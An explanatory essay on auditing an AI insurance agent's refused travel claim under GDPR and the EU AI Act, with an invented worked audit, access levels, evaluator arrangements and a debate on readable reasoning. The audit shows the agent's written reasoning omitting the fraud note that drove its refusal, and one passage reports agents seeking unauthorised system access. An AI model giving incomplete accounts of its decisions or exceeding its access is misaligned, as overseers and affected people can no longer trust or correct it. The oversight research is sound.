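Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The insurer's agent refused the claim without human involvement, so Article 22 probably applies if losing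 2,400 euros counts as significant. The medical certificate adds another restriction, because an automated decision can use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain data equal weight, and the score it showed her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court asked whether the information must let her check that the decision was really based on it. The court feared that any company could otherwise give a false explanation.

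The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company cannot meet this duty with a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and easy to understand. It must say which of the person's data the system used and explain any difference between the result it disclosed and the one used in the decision. The Court added that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

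By this standard, the agent's four steps are not an adequate explanation if the fraud note caused the refusal. Sending the traveller the whole run record would probably also be inadequate, because of its length. The ruling gives no test for whether an explanation is true. The remark about different data comes closest, because an insurer that uses a language model has to rerun the claim with different data to know how the decision would have changed.

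The traveller also has the simpler option of requesting a copy of their personal data under Article 15. A note describing them as a probable fraudster is personal data. The insurer may have to protect the employee who wrote it, perhaps by removing the name, but the copy could still reveal an influence on the decision that the refusal letter omits.

Three articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant, all for systems that it classifies as high-risk. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, with an appropriate level of traceability, but does not require them to record reasons. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer, here the insurer, to interpret the output. Of the three, only Article 86 gives rights to the person affected, who can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's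 role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already grant that right, so it may be most useful when an employee makes the final decision based on an AI system's advice.

The usual event logs may not satisfy even Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor delegation between people and AI, which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not capture. For the refused claim, such a log would include the note but might not show who wrote it or whether that person expected the agent to act on it.

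The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has postponed Articles 12 and 13. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement does not name Article 86, and according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI (2026)*, the provisions that were not postponed apply from 2 August 2026, so Article 86 should already be in effect. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and a company could argue that Article 86 does not cover any systems before then. High-risk systems already in use by that date are also exempt until their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

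The Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so the three articles probably don't apply to an agent that handles travel claims, and the traveller may not benefit from them.

| Provision | What it requires | The actual reasons? | Test of their truth | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Explanation of an automated decision | Yes, under C-203/22 | None | Applies |
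| AI Act, Article 12 | Event logs | No | None | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for the deployer | No | None | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Implied at most | None | Applies, but its reach is uncertain |

### An audit in eight steps

The following procedure is a synthesis of published methods, not an established standard. Researchers have tested its parts separately.

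1. Fix the question and who is asking it.
2. Secure the run record and check its integrity.
3. Check each written step against its evidence.
4. Replay the decision unchanged to learn how much it varies.
5. Change the inputs under suspicion.
6. Edit the written steps.
7. Test inside the model, if the weights are available.
8. Report each finding with its uncertainty.

Unchanged replays come first to provide a baseline. Input changes come next, before edits to the text, because an input may already have shaped the text.

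Suppose the traveller complains and the insurer hires an outside auditor. All the results below are invented.

#### The question and the record

The auditor first writes down the traveller's two questions, which are whether the fraud note contributed to the refusal and whether the letter gives the real reasons. The insurer also wants to know whether the agent is fit to handle next month's claims, but answering that would require a sample of many claims.

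The auditor then lists the inputs to change: the note, the certificate's date, the claims history and the customer's name. Fixing the list in advance guards against false discoveries. An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant changes at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to appear significant by chance.

Next, the auditor copies the claim file as it stood on the day of the refusal, the model's weights and settings, the stored tool results and the four steps. The hashes match the log, so nobody has altered the documents since then. The note has no author or date. An employee remembers typing it after a phone call but kept no record of the reasons for it.

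Solozobov distinguishes between having enough data to replay a decision and having enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. The insurer can replay the refusal, but nobody can now judge whether the suspicion of fraud was reasonable.

The evidence check is quick. It finds no false statement, and the auditor marks step 4 as a judgement because no document defines "promptly".

#### Replays and changed inputs

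The auditor runs the unchanged claim 20 times with new random seeds, reusing the stored tool results. The agent refuses the claim 18 times, citing the late certificate in 13 refusals and the earlier claims in the other 5. It never mentions the note. The stated reason varies while the outcome stays stable, which is a reason for suspicion, though the agent might have two adequate reasons and write down only one each time.

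Either the certificate or the note could be enough for a refusal on its own, or the refusal could require both, so the auditor tests all four combinations 20 times each.

| Refusals in 20 runs | With the fraud note | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Late certificate | 18 | 6 |
| Certificate on time | 9 | 0 |

Removing the note lowers the refusal rate by 60 percentage points (95% interval 30 to 77). Replacing the late certificate with an on-time one lowers it by 45 points (16 to 66). The agent refuses less than half the time when only one of these problems is present, and nearly always when both are. Its stated reason is therefore real but incomplete.

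The auditor also replaces the fraud note with a harmless one, "received Tuesday". The agent then refuses 7 times in 20, about as often as with no note, so the fraud note's effect seems to come from the accusation and not from the presence of a note.

With a different customer name, the agent refuses in 17 of 20 runs. With an empty claims history, it refuses in 16 of 20, a drop of 10 percentage points from the original rate, with an interval from −13 to 33. Twenty runs are too few to rule out an effect of the claims history, which could have raised the refusal rate by up to 33 percentage points.

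#### Edits and internal tests

For the editing test, the auditor keeps steps 1 to 3 and lets the agent continue. The agent refuses in 19 of 20 runs. The auditor then inserts the sentence "I take promptly to mean within a week" and repeats the test. The agent refuses 13 times. In 9 of those refusals it cites the earlier claims instead of lateness, and in the other 4 it still cites lateness, which contradicts the inserted sentence.

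So the agent's reading of "promptly" probably affects the decision (a drop of 30 points, interval 5 to 52), but the agent often finds another way to refuse.

The insurer has the weights, so the auditor can also try activation patching. The auditor uses a twin claim whose certificate is eight days late. When the activations from step 2 of the twin's run are copied into the original run, step 4 mentions "eight days" in 15 of 20 runs. Copying activations at an unrelated word never produces that mention. The agent evidently uses the date from step 2 when it writes step 4. This is useful to know but does little to answer the traveller's question, so an auditor with a tight budget could have skipped the test.

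#### The graded findings

If the interval excludes zero, the auditor calls the finding strong when a placebo has ruled out an obvious alternative, and moderate when there was no placebo.

| Finding | Refusals in 20 runs | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The fraud note made refusal more likely | 18 with it, 6 without | Strong |
| The late certificate made refusal more likely | 18 late, 9 on time | Moderate |
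| The agent's reading of "promptly" affected the decision | 19 as written, 13 edited | Moderate |
| The claims history affected the decision | 18 with it, 16 without | Not shown |
| The order of the documents affected the decision | No runs | Not tested |

The main finding then reads: "Without the fraud note, the outcome changed in 14 of 20 reruns, compared with 2 of 20 when the note stayed in. The agent never mentions the note." The comparison is essential because some of the 14 changes could have happened even with the note left in. The word "never" is also uncertain, since the true rate of mentions could still be as high as 16% if none of 20 runs mentions the note.

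If the measured rates are exact, the chance that the note decided the original refusal is again between 67% and 78%.

The traveller needs only a short version: "Your certificate was dated three days after departure, and an employee had marked your claim as probable fraud. Without that mark, our system would probably have paid." This tells the traveller what to dispute and follows the form the Court suggested. The insurer should also have a person decide the claim again without seeing the note.

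### What each level of access allows

This audit was possible because the insurer runs an open-weight model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual term, "black-box access", for access limited to a system's inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes the model's internals. The table divides access into more levels and counts the runs in this invented audit.

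| Access | What it adds | Runs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Replays and changed inputs, if the auditor can submit test claims | 140 | The insurer; the traveller sees one answer and cannot rerun it |
| Summary of the reasoning | A partial check of the stated grounds | 140 | Customers of most leading hosted models, on request |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the note is mentioned; edits, if the system can continue from altered text | 180 | Users of open-weight models, the developer, selected evaluators |
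| Weights | Activation patching, and replays after the vendor withdraws a model | 220 | Users of open-weight models, the developer |

Black-box access can reveal a lot when the auditor already suspects a particular influence. The strongest finding, that the note made refusal more likely, required only changing the inputs and comparing the answers. Raw reasoning is more useful for finding influences that nobody suspected, and for showing that the agent itself left out the note, which a summary cannot establish.

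Computing is a small part of the cost of auditing one claim. If each run processes 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost 2 euros, all 220 runs cost 4.40 euros. Two days of a specialist's time might cost 1,200 euros, half the value of the claim.

### Access for outside evaluators

A few outsiders can read the raw reasoning of closed models under contract. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR again received raw reasoning for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this time under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

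In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. The assessors can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

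In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the published evidence is incomplete, but they cannot check the conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached different conclusions from it.

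These agreements are for assessing powerful models and their risks, and the traveller cannot use them to have a refusal examined. But the insurer's auditor could adopt METR's practice of stating which findings depend on material the reader cannot see.

### Should AI systems have to reason readably?

O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not come at the expense of scrutability (how well people can inspect what a system does and why). They begin with the security incidents of 2026, including a multiday operation in which OpenAI's internal agents sought unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

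Readable reasoning is useful in such incidents because investigators cannot easily replay them. The insurer can run a stored claim 20 times, but an agent that spends days inside live systems changes them as it works, so its written reasoning may be the best remaining evidence of what it was trying to do.

This evidence may also become scarcer. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the UK's AI Security Institute and concluded in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. They want developers to report changes that affect oversight and to design systems that preserve the means of oversight.

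A law requiring readable reasoning would not be enough on its own, because the agent's four steps are readable but omit the note. Penalties for what the reasoning contains could also push developers to make it look respectable. A legal requirement to keep the reasoning and test it against reruns would be harder to meet just by making the reasoning read well.

Readable reasoning may be unnecessary for some decisions. A competent handler can decide the traveller's claim from scratch without knowing how the agent reached its answer. That would settle this claim, but the insurer would not learn whether the same kind of note had led the agent to refuse other claims.

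#### Trade secrets

Companies often object that disclosure would expose their technology. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* accepts that some of these claims are true but considers others a way to avoid accountability. It gives the example of the American insurer UnitedHealth. According to a Senate investigation, the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once its nH Predict system went live. UnitedHealth resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents, including some on how its AI review board works.

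The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company claiming its logic is a trade secret must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person affected by the decision may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

Developers have a better case for keeping raw reasoning secret than for keeping audit results secret, because competitors could use the raw reasoning to train their own models. Reporting that the agent refused 18 times with the note and 6 times without it reveals nothing about how the model works.

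#### Privacy

A full run record contains medical details and may name doctors, relatives or employees. The Court's procedure for trade secrets also covers other people's personal data, so an authority can examine a record that the traveller may not see in full.

Reruns can reduce the need for such data. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the credit agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's own, so that she could check whether her information was accurate. The insurer's auditor needs only the traveller's file, because the auditor compares only versions of the same claim.

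#### Cost

Developers might have to give up some efficiency to keep reasoning readable, for example by rejecting designs that do more of their reasoning without text. It is hard for outsiders to estimate how much this would hurt developers, and it could hurt them a lot if competitors in other countries didn't have to do the same.

The insurer's cost is easier to estimate. Auditing all 10,000 monthly refusals in full would take 2.2 million runs and far more specialist time than any insurer would pay for. But if 500 of those refusals contain a fraud note, running each 20 times with the note and 20 times without it takes 20,000 runs, which would cost about 400 euros at the same invented price. Deleting the notes before the agent reads the file would cost even less.
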